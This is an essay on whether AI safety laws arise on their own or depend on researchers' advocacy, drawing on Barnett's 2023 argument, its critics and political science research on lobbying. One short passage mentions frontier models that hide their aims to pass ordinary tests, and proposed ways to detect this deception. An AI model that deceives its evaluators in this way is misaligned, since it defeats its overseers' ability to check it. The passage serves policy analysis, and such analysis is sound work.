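# Does AI safety legislation arrive on its own, or does advocacy by worried researchers produce it?

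## What do the two sides claim?

AI safety legislation is binding law meant to prevent physical or large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. The term excludes guidelines, executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments, which a president or a company can drop without asking a legislature. As of December 2026, few such laws cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The US Congress has enacted none of the several proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

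Some people who follow AI policy hold the default view, that substantial AI safety legislation will come without special effort by worried researchers. They reason that governments have regulated earlier technologies and will do the same with AI. Others hold the advocacy view, that the legislation, or the parts of it that matter, depends on that effort. Worried researchers are people with technical knowledge of a technology who publicly warn of its dangers, whether they work inside or outside the industry. Advocacy is any deliberate effort to change policy, including open letters, public campaigns, lobbying, drafting bills and advising officials.

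The answer affects how people use their money and careers. If legislation is coming anyway, someone who campaigns for regulation in general adds little, and would do better to improve the wording of the rules or work on a problem that no government will take up. If it isn't, and that person stops campaigning, nobody else might take their place.

### Barnett's case for the default view

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) is the most developed statement of the default view. Barnett posted it on 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He addressed it mainly to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of them regard AI as a threat to human survival.

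Barnett criticized their stories about the future for assuming, usually without saying so, that unless researchers close to the movement stepped in, the wider society would either miss the danger until too late or do little about it. He called this the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". One example was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, in which AI systems cause a series of alarming incidents and the public forgets each one as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had written about this kind of pessimism since 2016, objected that people would react quite differently to harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grew more powerful every year. Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point.

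The assumption had once made more sense. In 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, described a small team in a basement whose program goes from powerless to dominant in weeks or hours. In that scenario, lawmakers have no time to respond because the technology does nothing visible until the end. Barnett thought that by 2023 this picture no longer matched the industry, which was releasing its systems to the public on a large scale.

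Barnett cited events from the preceding months as evidence. Biden's order touched on many aspects of AI risk and, according to Keegan (2023) in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety. Prominent AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, an open letter had called for a pause in the scaling of models, and Congress had held a hearing on AI risk. All this happened while AI was still, in his words, "relatively harmless". He inferred from the timing that impressive new language models, not a special push by effective altruists, had prompted these events.

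None of these items is safety legislation. One was an executive order and the others were meetings, letters and talk, so the step from them to binding law needed an argument of its own. Barnett offered three reasons for expecting it:

- People think ahead, and often rely on well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow noticeably over years, which leaves time to demonstrate failures and study them.
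- Not dying is a natural thing for people to care about.

The appeal to experts helps his opponents as much as it helps him. If governments act because they listen to people who understand the technology, those people have to speak to them, and a researcher who briefs officials about a danger is doing advocacy.

Barnett then put the probability at 60 to 90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception matters to safety researchers because a model that hides its aims could pass ordinary tests. The rules might require testing a model in a simulated environment, questioning it after altering its internal weights, or having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers. He raised the range to 75 to 94% if transformative AI arrived before 2035. He claimed only that regulators would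 require something of this kind and tighten it as evidence of the difficulty built up, not that the methods would work in every case.

Barnett concluded that effective altruists should worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong bipartisan support to curb piracy. The act also made it illegal to break digital locks even where no copying followed, and some critics say it discouraged cryptography research. Fearing similarly hasty AI rules, Barnett favoured cautious policymaking guided by experts over "blanket public advocacy". He also wanted more attention for problems that governments might never address, such as long-term drift in AI systems' values.

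Barnett went further a few months later, in April 2024. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had opened in 2020, he wrote that societies tend to regulate technologies too heavily and that he could hardly name one that was clearly underregulated. If so, more advocacy would do harm by pushing an already strong response past the best level. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as counterexamples. Gain-of-function research makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Greenblatt added that AI needed much stricter security against theft, even ignoring the problem of controlling it. Barnett asked why biology needed tighter rules, and neither gave a count of technologies that could settle how common overregulation is.

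Barnett has since helped start Mechanize, an AI company, and openly works to speed up AI. He later acknowledged that he stands to profit from his position but said he formed his core views before he could gain much from them. The essay's date supports this, and its argument does not depend on his motives.

### What the critics replied

One of the first commenters on Barnett's essay replied that the policies he listed did not "just happen", because people had put a huge amount of work into them, many of them from the AI safety community. The commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson from Barnett's, that a concerted effort to govern AI could succeed and its supporters should do more of it. Another commenter agreed that most of the recent gains would not have occurred without that community, and expected the need for advocates to grow as opponents of regulation lobbied harder.

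Several items on the list were themselves advocacy. The extinction statement, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, came from the Center for AI Safety, a group that exists to reduce such risks. Another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, organised the letter asking for a pause. At the hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation and, as Keegan noted, warned that the technology could "go quite wrong". Whether this was also advocacy depends on whether worried company heads count as advocates.

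Commenters also described a slower kind of influence. Ulrik Horn cited a ranking of AI think tanks that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above older bodies such as Chatham House. Siebe Rozendal doubted the ranking but agreed about the influence, arguing that effective altruists had spent years making extinction concerns respectable, which made it easy for eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to read the arguments and speak up. On this account, Barnett's inference from timing fails. ChatGPT may well explain why politicians paid attention in 2023 and not in 2019, but not why some of them then chose tests of dangerous capabilities. Timing cannot separate the two causes, because the new models prompted the advocates' statements in the same months that the government acted.

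Another commenter proposed testing this by looking at places where worry about extinction had less influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by 2022, and in 2023 it issued rules on generative AI that called for checks on training data and for red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The EU had drafted its AI Act before fears of extinction were widespread. The commenter concluded that there was plenty of support for AI regulation in general, but that key provisions of Biden's order seemed to reflect concerns about extinction. Without the people who held those concerns, the commenter argued, the administration would probably have produced something closer to its earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document on issues such as discrimination and privacy.

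This is the most useful contribution to the exchange, because it compares cases instead of relying on impressions and divides the question in a way that neither side had. As a test, it has weaknesses. Another participant quoted Chinese technical papers from 2018 and 2019 that already discussed AI systems threatening human life and improving themselves, so the worry already existed in China. The commenter also conceded that China's red-teaming standard defined misbehaviour in its own way and did not focus on catastrophe. The Chinese rules are clearly substantial. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes extensive vetting of training data and models before release, which is more burdensome than anything in President Trump's recent order on AI. Barnett welcomed the test and said he had drawn exactly the same lesson.

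Other critics doubted that the trend would last. Harrison Durland feared that governments would delay action, water it down or aim it at lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis, and he asked for base rates on how often political talk leads to action. One commenter gave a roughly 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers would call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Another expected regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, and noted that tobacco and asbestos did harm for decades before regulation seriously restrained them.

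Trump rescinded the order after returning to office, although the Stimson Center, in *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*, expected him to restore some of it. Attention in 2023 may also have been shallower than it looked. Fortune (2026) reports that the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated for years among researchers and on effective altruist forums but was largely absent from the floor of the US Senate, and that senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz only recently began to discuss it.

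Barnett had an answer to this objection that deserves some weight. He said his claim was about where policy was heading, not whether the policies of 2023 were sufficient. Governments had written those policies when AI had barely touched the economy, and he expected much stricter ones as it became part of ordinary life. By June 2026, pressure for federal rules was coming from more than one direction. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in which OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, just after a White House executive order and alongside a draft bill with sponsors from both parties.

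### How far apart they are

When pressed on what he opposed, Barnett said his main target was public campaigning. He denied recommending complacency and said he supported the people who were trying to make policy well-targeted and well-founded. One critic replied that most specialists in AI governance were already doing that. Drafting bills and advising officials are forms of advocacy, so Barnett was in effect recommending one kind over another. A later post, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that governments blunder. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that those who want rules against extinction risks know very well that regulation can stifle progress or come under industry's control.

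The two sides agree that governments are willing to regulate AI in some form, and that bad rules are a real possibility. Barnett's position on the quality of the rules is less clear. He urged people to work on their content, but he also predicted that governments would adopt roughly what mainstream AI safety researchers would choose if they were in charge. If that prediction is right, such work can improve the rules only a little.

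The remaining disagreement is partly about how much government action is enough. Greg Colbourn thought it worrying that the British summit had not even considered a moratorium. Another commenter said that little short of a halt to AI development would ease their alarm, because nobody yet understands these systems as engineers understand a bridge or a reactor. Barnett saw no strong evidence that the problem was so hard. People who disagree about how hard the problem is can interpret the same law differently, either as confirming the default view or as a sign that governments are failing.

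The two sides also differ over how much persuasion legislators need. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that each policymaker has to pass through a series of stages before acting, and that campaigners have neglected even basic ways of helping them do so. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports that the campaign group ControlAI sent cold emails to British legislators, obtained 60 meetings and got 20 signatures on a statement taking extinction risk seriously. Those who agreed to meet were probably more open than their colleagues, and signing a statement is a much smaller step than passing a law. Still, the result fits both views. It suggests that politicians are easy to convince, as Barnett would expect, but also that these 20 had not made such a commitment until somebody asked.

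Barnett's forecast cannot decide between the views. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put his question about rules on deception at 82% in 2026, within his original range. Another of its questions, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, had by then resolved to "no"; it concerned measures intended to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. A more demanding question, Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, stood at 45% for the United States before 2035. But all of these figures describe a world in which the advocates are hard at work. The effect of advocacy on the chance of a law is a difference between two probabilities:

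effect = P(law, with advocacy) − P(law, without advocacy)

The effect of advocacy is the chance of legislation with it minus the chance without it, all else the same. An 82% forecast estimates only the first chance. If the chance without advocacy is 80%, the campaigners add two percentage points; if it is 30%, they add 52. The same comparison applies separately to a law's timing, content and durability.

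When a critic put this objection to Barnett, he replied that predicting a world without intervention was "relatively valueless", because people worried about AI would almost certainly intervene. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to join a large existing campaign, who needs to know what one more person would add. It does not support the stronger claim in Barnett's essay that strong regulation is likely whatever the AI risk community does. That claim depends on what would happen without the community's efforts, which he did not estimate.

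Schubert made a related point in 2016, that predictions of disaster often fail because people hear them as warnings and act, which makes the pessimists look foolish. He added that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves in the same way. If enough worried researchers come to believe that governments will deal with AI unprompted, and stop prompting them, they withdraw some of the effort that may have made the forecast accurate.

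## How could one tell whether advocacy caused a law?

Advocacy caused a law, or some feature of it, if the law or feature would not exist had nobody campaigned for it and all else been the same. No one can observe that counterfactual, so it is hard to estimate how likely the law would have been without advocacy.

### Four things a campaign can change

Whether advocacy caused a law is really four questions, about passage (whether a legislature passes the law), timing (when it does so), content (what the law requires) and durability (whether the law survives and officials enforce it). A campaign may bring a law forward by ten years, or change its most important clause, even if the law would eventually have passed without it.

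A bill to replace the US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 had been before Congress for years when, in 1937, a Tennessee company sold a new sulfa drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than 100 people. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), most of the arguments over the bill were over by then but Congress had stalled, and the deaths hastened the bill's enactment in 1938. According to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions. On these accounts, the disaster changed the law's timing and content. It is less clear whether the bill needed the disaster to pass, because with most of its disputes settled it might have passed a few years later anyway.

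The people who get a bill passed often did not write its contents. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) point out in *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* that the American health care act of 2010 began as a seven-page bill on mortgage subsidies for service personnel and ended at over 900 pages. They therefore trace ideas rather than bills through Congress.

A law's durability takes the longest to judge. A Stanford Social Innovation Review essay on evaluating advocacy contrasts the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone, with airline deregulation, which lasted despite strong early opposition. A campaign that wins a law and then disbands may have changed less than it seemed to when the law passed.

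### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a law has an 8% chance of passing in any given year without advocacy and a 15% chance with it. If *p* is the yearly chance, the average wait is 1/*p* years, which gives 12.5 years without advocacy and 6.7 with it. The chance that the law passes within *n* years is

P(law within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Period | Without advocacy | With advocacy |
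|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 39% |
| 10 years | 57% | 80% |
| 30 years | 92% | 99% |

Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to campaign, if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Advocacy nearly doubles the chance of having a law within three years, so someone who expects the danger by then can fairly say that advocacy matters, though even with a campaign there will probably be no law that soon. The effect of advocacy is largest after about eight years, when it adds 24 points. After 30 years it adds only seven, so someone thinking that far ahead can fairly say that the law comes anyway.

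The example leaves out that the chance of a law passing in a given year jumps after an accident and falls when attention moves on, so a campaign might achieve nothing for a decade and then a great deal in one month. The table also doesn't account for some versions of the law being better than others.

A single law is weak evidence that advocacy works, as the same numbers show. If the campaign never blocks a law that would otherwise have passed, then eight of every 15 laws that pass with a campaign behind them would have passed in the same year without it. An observer who knows only that there was a campaign and that the law passed cannot tell those eight from the other seven.

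### Why the evidence misleads

Sometimes two causes, such as a disaster and a campaign in the same year, are each enough to produce a law. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Taking away either cause would leave the law in place, so the counterfactual test finds that neither caused it, which is absurd. It helps to ask about something narrower, such as the law's date or a particular clause, where the two causes would have had different results. In other cases, a law needs both a disaster and a ready bill. Each is then decisive, and their shares of the credit add up to more than 100%. The choice between accident and advocacy can therefore be a false one. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier accepts a similar correction, that rival explanations do not always exclude one another.

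The choice of cases can also mislead. A historian who studies only laws that passed will nearly always find advocates at work, but advocates may have been just as active where no law passed. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example of this selection bias. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept workers' organisations under control, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger sample the figure was 7%, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

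The East Asian countries were misleading because the whole region happened to grow fast, even though nobody had picked them for their growth. Well-known hazards could be misleading in the same way, since a hazard is often well known because of the law that followed it.

A fair test must include campaigns that failed. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years and report that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay describes one expensive failure. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions campaigned for over a decade, with large businesses and a former vice president on their side, in much the same way as the supporters of health reform. Their bill never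 reached the Senate floor, and according to the essay, the difference in outcome may have been "dumb luck". Even a random sample of lobbied issues leaves out hazards that governments regulated although nobody lobbied, and the default view depends on those cases.

Participants' accounts are plentiful but unreliable. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains that groups exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Rivals may also exaggerate a group's influence to cause a backlash. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain that campaign groups do. Official acknowledgement of a group's input is not much better as evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite an analysis of 854 American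 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to make their rule easier to defend in court.

Opponents also make advocates' influence harder to measure. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, advocates might want an 8 and industry a 0, and the law might come out at 4. If industry alone would have brought it down to 1, the advocates moved the law by three points, even though it is only half as strict as they wanted. A group that wanted a 4 and did nothing would get exactly what it wanted without having had any influence. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little.

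An estimate of what would have happened without the advocates should therefore include the opposing lobby, though perhaps not all of it. Some firms would have lobbied anyway, while others lobbied only because the campaign alarmed them. The estimate should exclude lobbying by the second group, or it will make the advocates appear more powerful than they were.

Timing also makes causation hard to judge, because good campaigners tend to wait for the right moment. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scandal that puts a problem on the political agenda. It can open a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. If advocates also campaign at such times,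 campaigns and laws will appear together even where the campaigns have no effect.

Barnett's argument from timing has the opposite weakness. Advocates do much of their work before a policy window opens, when they draft proposals and get to know officials, so this work doesn't show up as a burst of activity when governments act. The sociologist Verta Taylor, whom the same Stanford Social Innovation Review essay cites, found that a cause can lie dormant for decades and revive when conditions improve, if somebody keeps it going. Both views predict a quick response after a shock, so the timing of the response is evidence against the advocates' influence only if they had nothing ready beforehand.

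### Methods, and how far to trust them

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps between a campaign and a law from documents, interviews and press reports. Collier sorts the evidence by how much it can prove. A claim must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not prove it. For example, the claim that advocates shaped a clause fails unless they proposed it before the drafters settled on it. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false, such as an advocate's draft text reappearing in the statute. Collier's other two categories are weak clues, which make a claim only somewhat more or less plausible, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which is rare and confirms one explanation while eliminating the rest.

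Invented numbers again illustrate the difference. Suppose the chance of finding records of early contact between advocates and drafters is 95% if the advocates shaped a clause and 50% if they did not. Finding such records roughly doubles the odds that the advocates shaped it, and finding none cuts the odds to a tenth. Now suppose the chance of finding a copied draft is 30% if the advocates shaped the clause and 1% if they did not. Finding the draft multiplies the odds by 30, but failing to find it lowers them by less than a third, because advocates often influence a clause without leaving a draft.

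Software can now search bills for copied text. A program described in DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost perfectly with a 2012 Louisiana bill. A match like this is strong evidence of where a bill's wording came from, though both bills might have been copied from a third text. It is little evidence of why a bill passed, since the legislature might otherwise have passed a similar law with different wording.

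Dür says that process tracing tends to underestimate influence because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence, which a strict researcher may take as a sign that there was no influence. The method also has no agreed standard for measuring influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and helped to defeat it. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Separating influence on a law's content from influence on whether it passes would have removed much of that confusion. The main alternative, which compares what groups wanted with what they got, tends to overestimate influence, so Dür recommends using both methods.

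Comparing countries that faced the same hazard, one with active advocates and one without, comes closest to showing what would have happened without advocacy. The comparison works best when the advocates' presence has little to do with local politics, which is rare because people campaign where they expect governments to listen. Countries also copy each other's laws, so a country without advocates may adopt a rule that advocates won abroad, making their work look unnecessary.

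One can compare how the same politicians voted before and after a campaign, as with the US Senate votes on food and drug bills in 1903 and 1906. Their backgrounds and convictions will mostly have stayed the same, but much else may have changed, including the bill. A better test is whether legislators whose voters the campaign reached heavily moved further than those whose voters it barely reached. But roll calls miss the bills that leaders never allowed to come to a vote.

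Field experiments avoid most of these problems through random assignment. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. One experiment involved 81 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to a briefing from an advocate, a briefing from a legislative staffer or no briefing, and randomly chose which bills each briefing would cover. They then recorded which legislators cosponsored the bills. Because the assignment was random, a difference in cosponsorship larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the briefings.

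These experiments answer only a narrow question. The researchers intervened when the bills' wording was largely final, and the later experiments left out legislative leaders, whom lobbyists are least willing to leave to chance. The results would therefore not capture the influence of an advocate who helped write the bill or persuaded the one committee chair who mattered. Gaining a cosponsor also does not mean that a bill will become law. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, observe that many studies measure lobbying's effect on individual legislators, but few connect it to the final outcome of bills.

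### Questions to ask of each law

1. Who warned of the danger, what did they know, and what did they do besides warn?
2. Was there an accident, scandal or industry interest that could have produced a law without them?
3. Did their proposal exist before the window opened, and which of its provisions reached the statute?
4. Who opposed the law, and what would they have obtained if nobody had resisted them?
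5. What did governments do about the same hazard where such advocates were weak or absent?
6. Which of the four did the advocacy change: passage, timing (and by how many years), content or durability?

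## How much does organised advocacy change laws in general?

An estimate of what advocates achieved for one law should start from how often campaigns change laws. If they rarely do, it takes strong evidence to show that researchers brought about an AI law. Some political scientists have traced how issues reach a government's attention and become law, mostly through interviews and case histories. Others have counted the results of many campaigns or run experiments on politicians.

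### How an issue gets its chance

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why American officials take up some problems and ignore others. He concluded that three "streams" run through politics largely independently of one another (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). The problem stream consists of conditions that officials come to see as theirs to fix, often after an accident. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens. Kingdon was building on an older theory of organisations in which people who already have a solution look for a problem it might solve, so a proposal can be years older than the crisis that gets it adopted.

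Experts rarely open a policy window, because they don't control events such as accidents and elections, but they may have a proposal ready when one opens. Signé writes that the strongest proposals are well thought out, technically workable and easy to put into practice. Officials would struggle to write one from scratch in the weeks after a disaster. Academics and analysts do much of this work out of public view. Political scientists call a network of such experts an epistemic community if its members share causal beliefs and policy aims and have access to decision-makers.

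On Kingdon's account, experts therefore influence a law's content more than its timing. They also affect whether it passes if officials would otherwise have had no workable proposal before the window closed, but not if officials could have borrowed an adequate one from another country.

Later scholars added that a proposal can reach the agenda and still fail. Herweg and colleagues, whom Signé cites, distinguish an agenda window from a later decision window, in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether a proposal passes. Øvald argued in 2024 that the first window produces only a commitment to act, which people skilled at building coalitions then have to turn into policy. Researchers who persuade a government to promise action may have little to contribute to building those coalitions.

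Critics complain that the framework is too flexible to test, because in hindsight a researcher can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment behind almost any law. The framework is still popular, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes how researchers have extended it to the later stages of lawmaking.

### Long quiet, then sudden change

Frank Baumgartner, who later led the study of 98 lobbying issues, and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that most policies stay the same for long periods because a "policy monopoly" often controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy changes when outsiders break that control, sometimes by taking the issue to a different institution, such as a court or another level of government. They called this pattern of long stability and sharp change punctuated equilibrium.

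Attention to an issue can be self-reinforcing. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) gives the example of American crime policy in the mid-1980s. Rising crime drew media and public attention, which led to new policies, which drew more attention, and the cycle continued after crime had stopped rising. Federal budgets also change unevenly. Baumgartner and colleagues reproduce the yearly changes in 60 categories of US spending from 1948 to 2000. Most were very small, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were scarce.

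If policy moves in this way, several years without results are little evidence that a campaign will fail, because campaigns that eventually succeed also go through such periods. Experts shut out by a policy monopoly may also do better by taking their arguments to another institution than by repeating them to the same officials.

Kingdon's interviewees thought the media played a small role, while Baumgartner and Jones thought coverage amplified some issues and directed officials towards them over others. Wolfe and colleagues describe a later model in which media coverage affected how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did. A public campaign that mainly produces headlines might therefore change a law's timing more than its chance of passing.

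### Which disasters lead to laws

In the default view, governments act partly because accidents prompt them to. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated their field. But they did not automatically create an opportunity to change policy. According to Signé's summary, much depended on whether the public was already interested in the subject, whether the causes and harms were clear, and whether organised groups were ready to mobilise. After a disaster, some of those groups try to widen the debate and others try to contain it.

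Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Birkland, the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. The damage in Alaska was easy to see and its cause was obvious. Congress also had proposals to work from, because legislators had been arguing over them since the mid-1970s.

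A policy community that already exists when a disaster happens can present it as a failure that a law could have prevented, offer a proposal, and keep pressing for it after press coverage fades. Building such a community takes years, while the coverage may last only months. A disaster can also cause people to organise, but often too late to get a law passed in response.

Birkland's findings count against the simplest form of the default view, in which an accident is enough to produce a law. They also suggest that a well-prepared community may wait a long time for an event that leads to legislation. They don't prove that laws require an organised community, because Birkland compared only a few kinds of hazard, and groups may organise most readily around the dangers that would move governments anyway.

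### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The best numbers come from Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials during the last two years of the Clinton administration and the first two of George W. Bush's. The study covers 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates that Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The table counts the issues by outcome.

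| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, as the theory of punctuated equilibrium predicts. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that this happens because legislators have more problems than they can attend to, so they tend to leave a policy alone until someone convinces them it is seriously flawed, and by then small adjustments no longer seem worth the trouble.

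Four years is a short period for lobbying. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the study's first two-year period and continued after it. PPI, a Washington think tank, said a longer study might have found change on more than half of the issues. This is plausible, because ten of the 68 issues with no change after two years changed in the next two, and at that rate about half of all the issues would have changed after six years.

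Money and other resources predicted success poorly. The side with more of a given resource got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on whether the resource was campaign donations, lobbying budgets, members or something else. In the published book, Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain under 5% of the difference in success. One reason is that a strong lobby provokes another on the other side, so most fights were fairly even. Another reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together, so they won or lost together regardless of what each spent.

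Money may still matter despite this finding. On the seven issues where defenders of existing policy had far more resources than their challengers, policy changed on only one. Industries may also have won their main advantages years earlier and now only need to prevent change.

The president's support mattered much more. In the study's statistical model, a side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, so part of this gap probably reflects their choice of issues. It still suggests that a researcher who persuades senior officials can achieve more than one who persuades the same number of ordinary legislators. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials, which makes it harder to separate what governments do unprompted from what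 advocates get them to do.

Two of the issues concerned safety at work. Congress passed a law on needle injuries in hospitals with no votes against it, and nobody tried to repeal it. Labour unions campaigned for many years for rules to protect workers with physically demanding jobs, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Congress revoked them shortly after Bush took office, before they had taken effect.

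### Experiments on legislators and mayors

Somebody was lobbying on every issue in the Washington study, so it cannot show how many of the 40 changes would have happened anyway. Experiments have the comparison group this study lacks, but they measure much smaller outcomes.

In Camp and colleagues' experiment with bills on veterans' affairs, legislators cosponsored 16.3% of bills when they received no briefing, 13.5% after a briefing from the advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, and 26.7% after the legislative staffer gave them the same information. The three groups of bills happened to differ in popularity. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about four percentage points, and they could not distinguish the advocate's effect from zero.

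Their other three experiments each involved about 200 legislators in a northern state. Lobbyists for colleges sent research on education funding to randomly chosen legislators and asked them to support it on Twitter. No more than 3.4% of any group did so, and those who had received the research were no more likely to tweet than the rest. With so few tweets, these experiments can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

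Camp and colleagues report mixed results from other experiments. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that legislators' public support for an education budget rose by 12 percentage points when a lobbyist took their staff to dinner to discuss it, but not when the lobbyist made the same pitch in the capitol building.

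The difference between the advocate and the staffer suggests that legislators respond to information but discount it when it comes from someone with a cause. A worried researcher whom a committee asks for advice may be as persuasive as the staffer, but may lose some of legislators' trust by joining a campaign. None of these experiments tested that. Even if joining a campaign does reduce trust, a campaign might be the reason the committee asked for advice.

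Politicians were more responsive in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments run with an association of Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. About three quarters changed their estimates of what such a programme would achieve, and officials changed their estimates more after reading about larger studies.

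The second experiment tested whether research changed policy. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on evidence that tax reminder letters increase payment. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Surveys of local officials 15 to 24 months later showed that attending had raised a municipality's chance of using such letters by ten percentage points, from a base of 32%. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the gain across all the invited municipalities was about four points.

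That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, and it lasted more than a year. But the letters were cheap and simple, and a trusted organisation presented the evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem. Brazilian mayors also have considerable power to adopt such a policy themselves, whereas a safety law has to pass a legislature and usually imposes costs on firms that will fight it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about experts who advise a willing official than about those who need to win a vote.

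### Do the averages apply to AI?

These results are a problem for both views. Policy stayed the same on 58 of 98 issues for four years, even with professional lobbyists at work. So governments don't act on every problem brought to them, and most campaigns for change fail within that time. Campaigns against change succeed far more often, and protecting existing policy was the most common goal in the study. This favours opponents of regulation before a law passes and those who want to keep the law afterwards.

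However, most lobbying in the study concerned adjustments to existing programmes, where earlier fights had established a balance between the interested groups. A new technology that worries the public may have no such balance, and no policy monopoly to keep outsiders away.

Attention may also make policy change more likely. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues in the study's two highest categories of public and official attention, compared with 21 of the 64 in the two lowest. In their own test, which used all four categories, Baumgartner and colleagues found that the pattern could be due to chance. They add that the prospect of change may attract attention, since three of the four most prominent issues with significant change were major presidential initiatives.

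Public concern has a drawback for advocates because it also brings in opponents. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whom Signé cites, call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that can influence how officials see a problem, which solutions they consider and how the politics develops. A little-publicised proposal on an obscure subject may meet no organised opposition.

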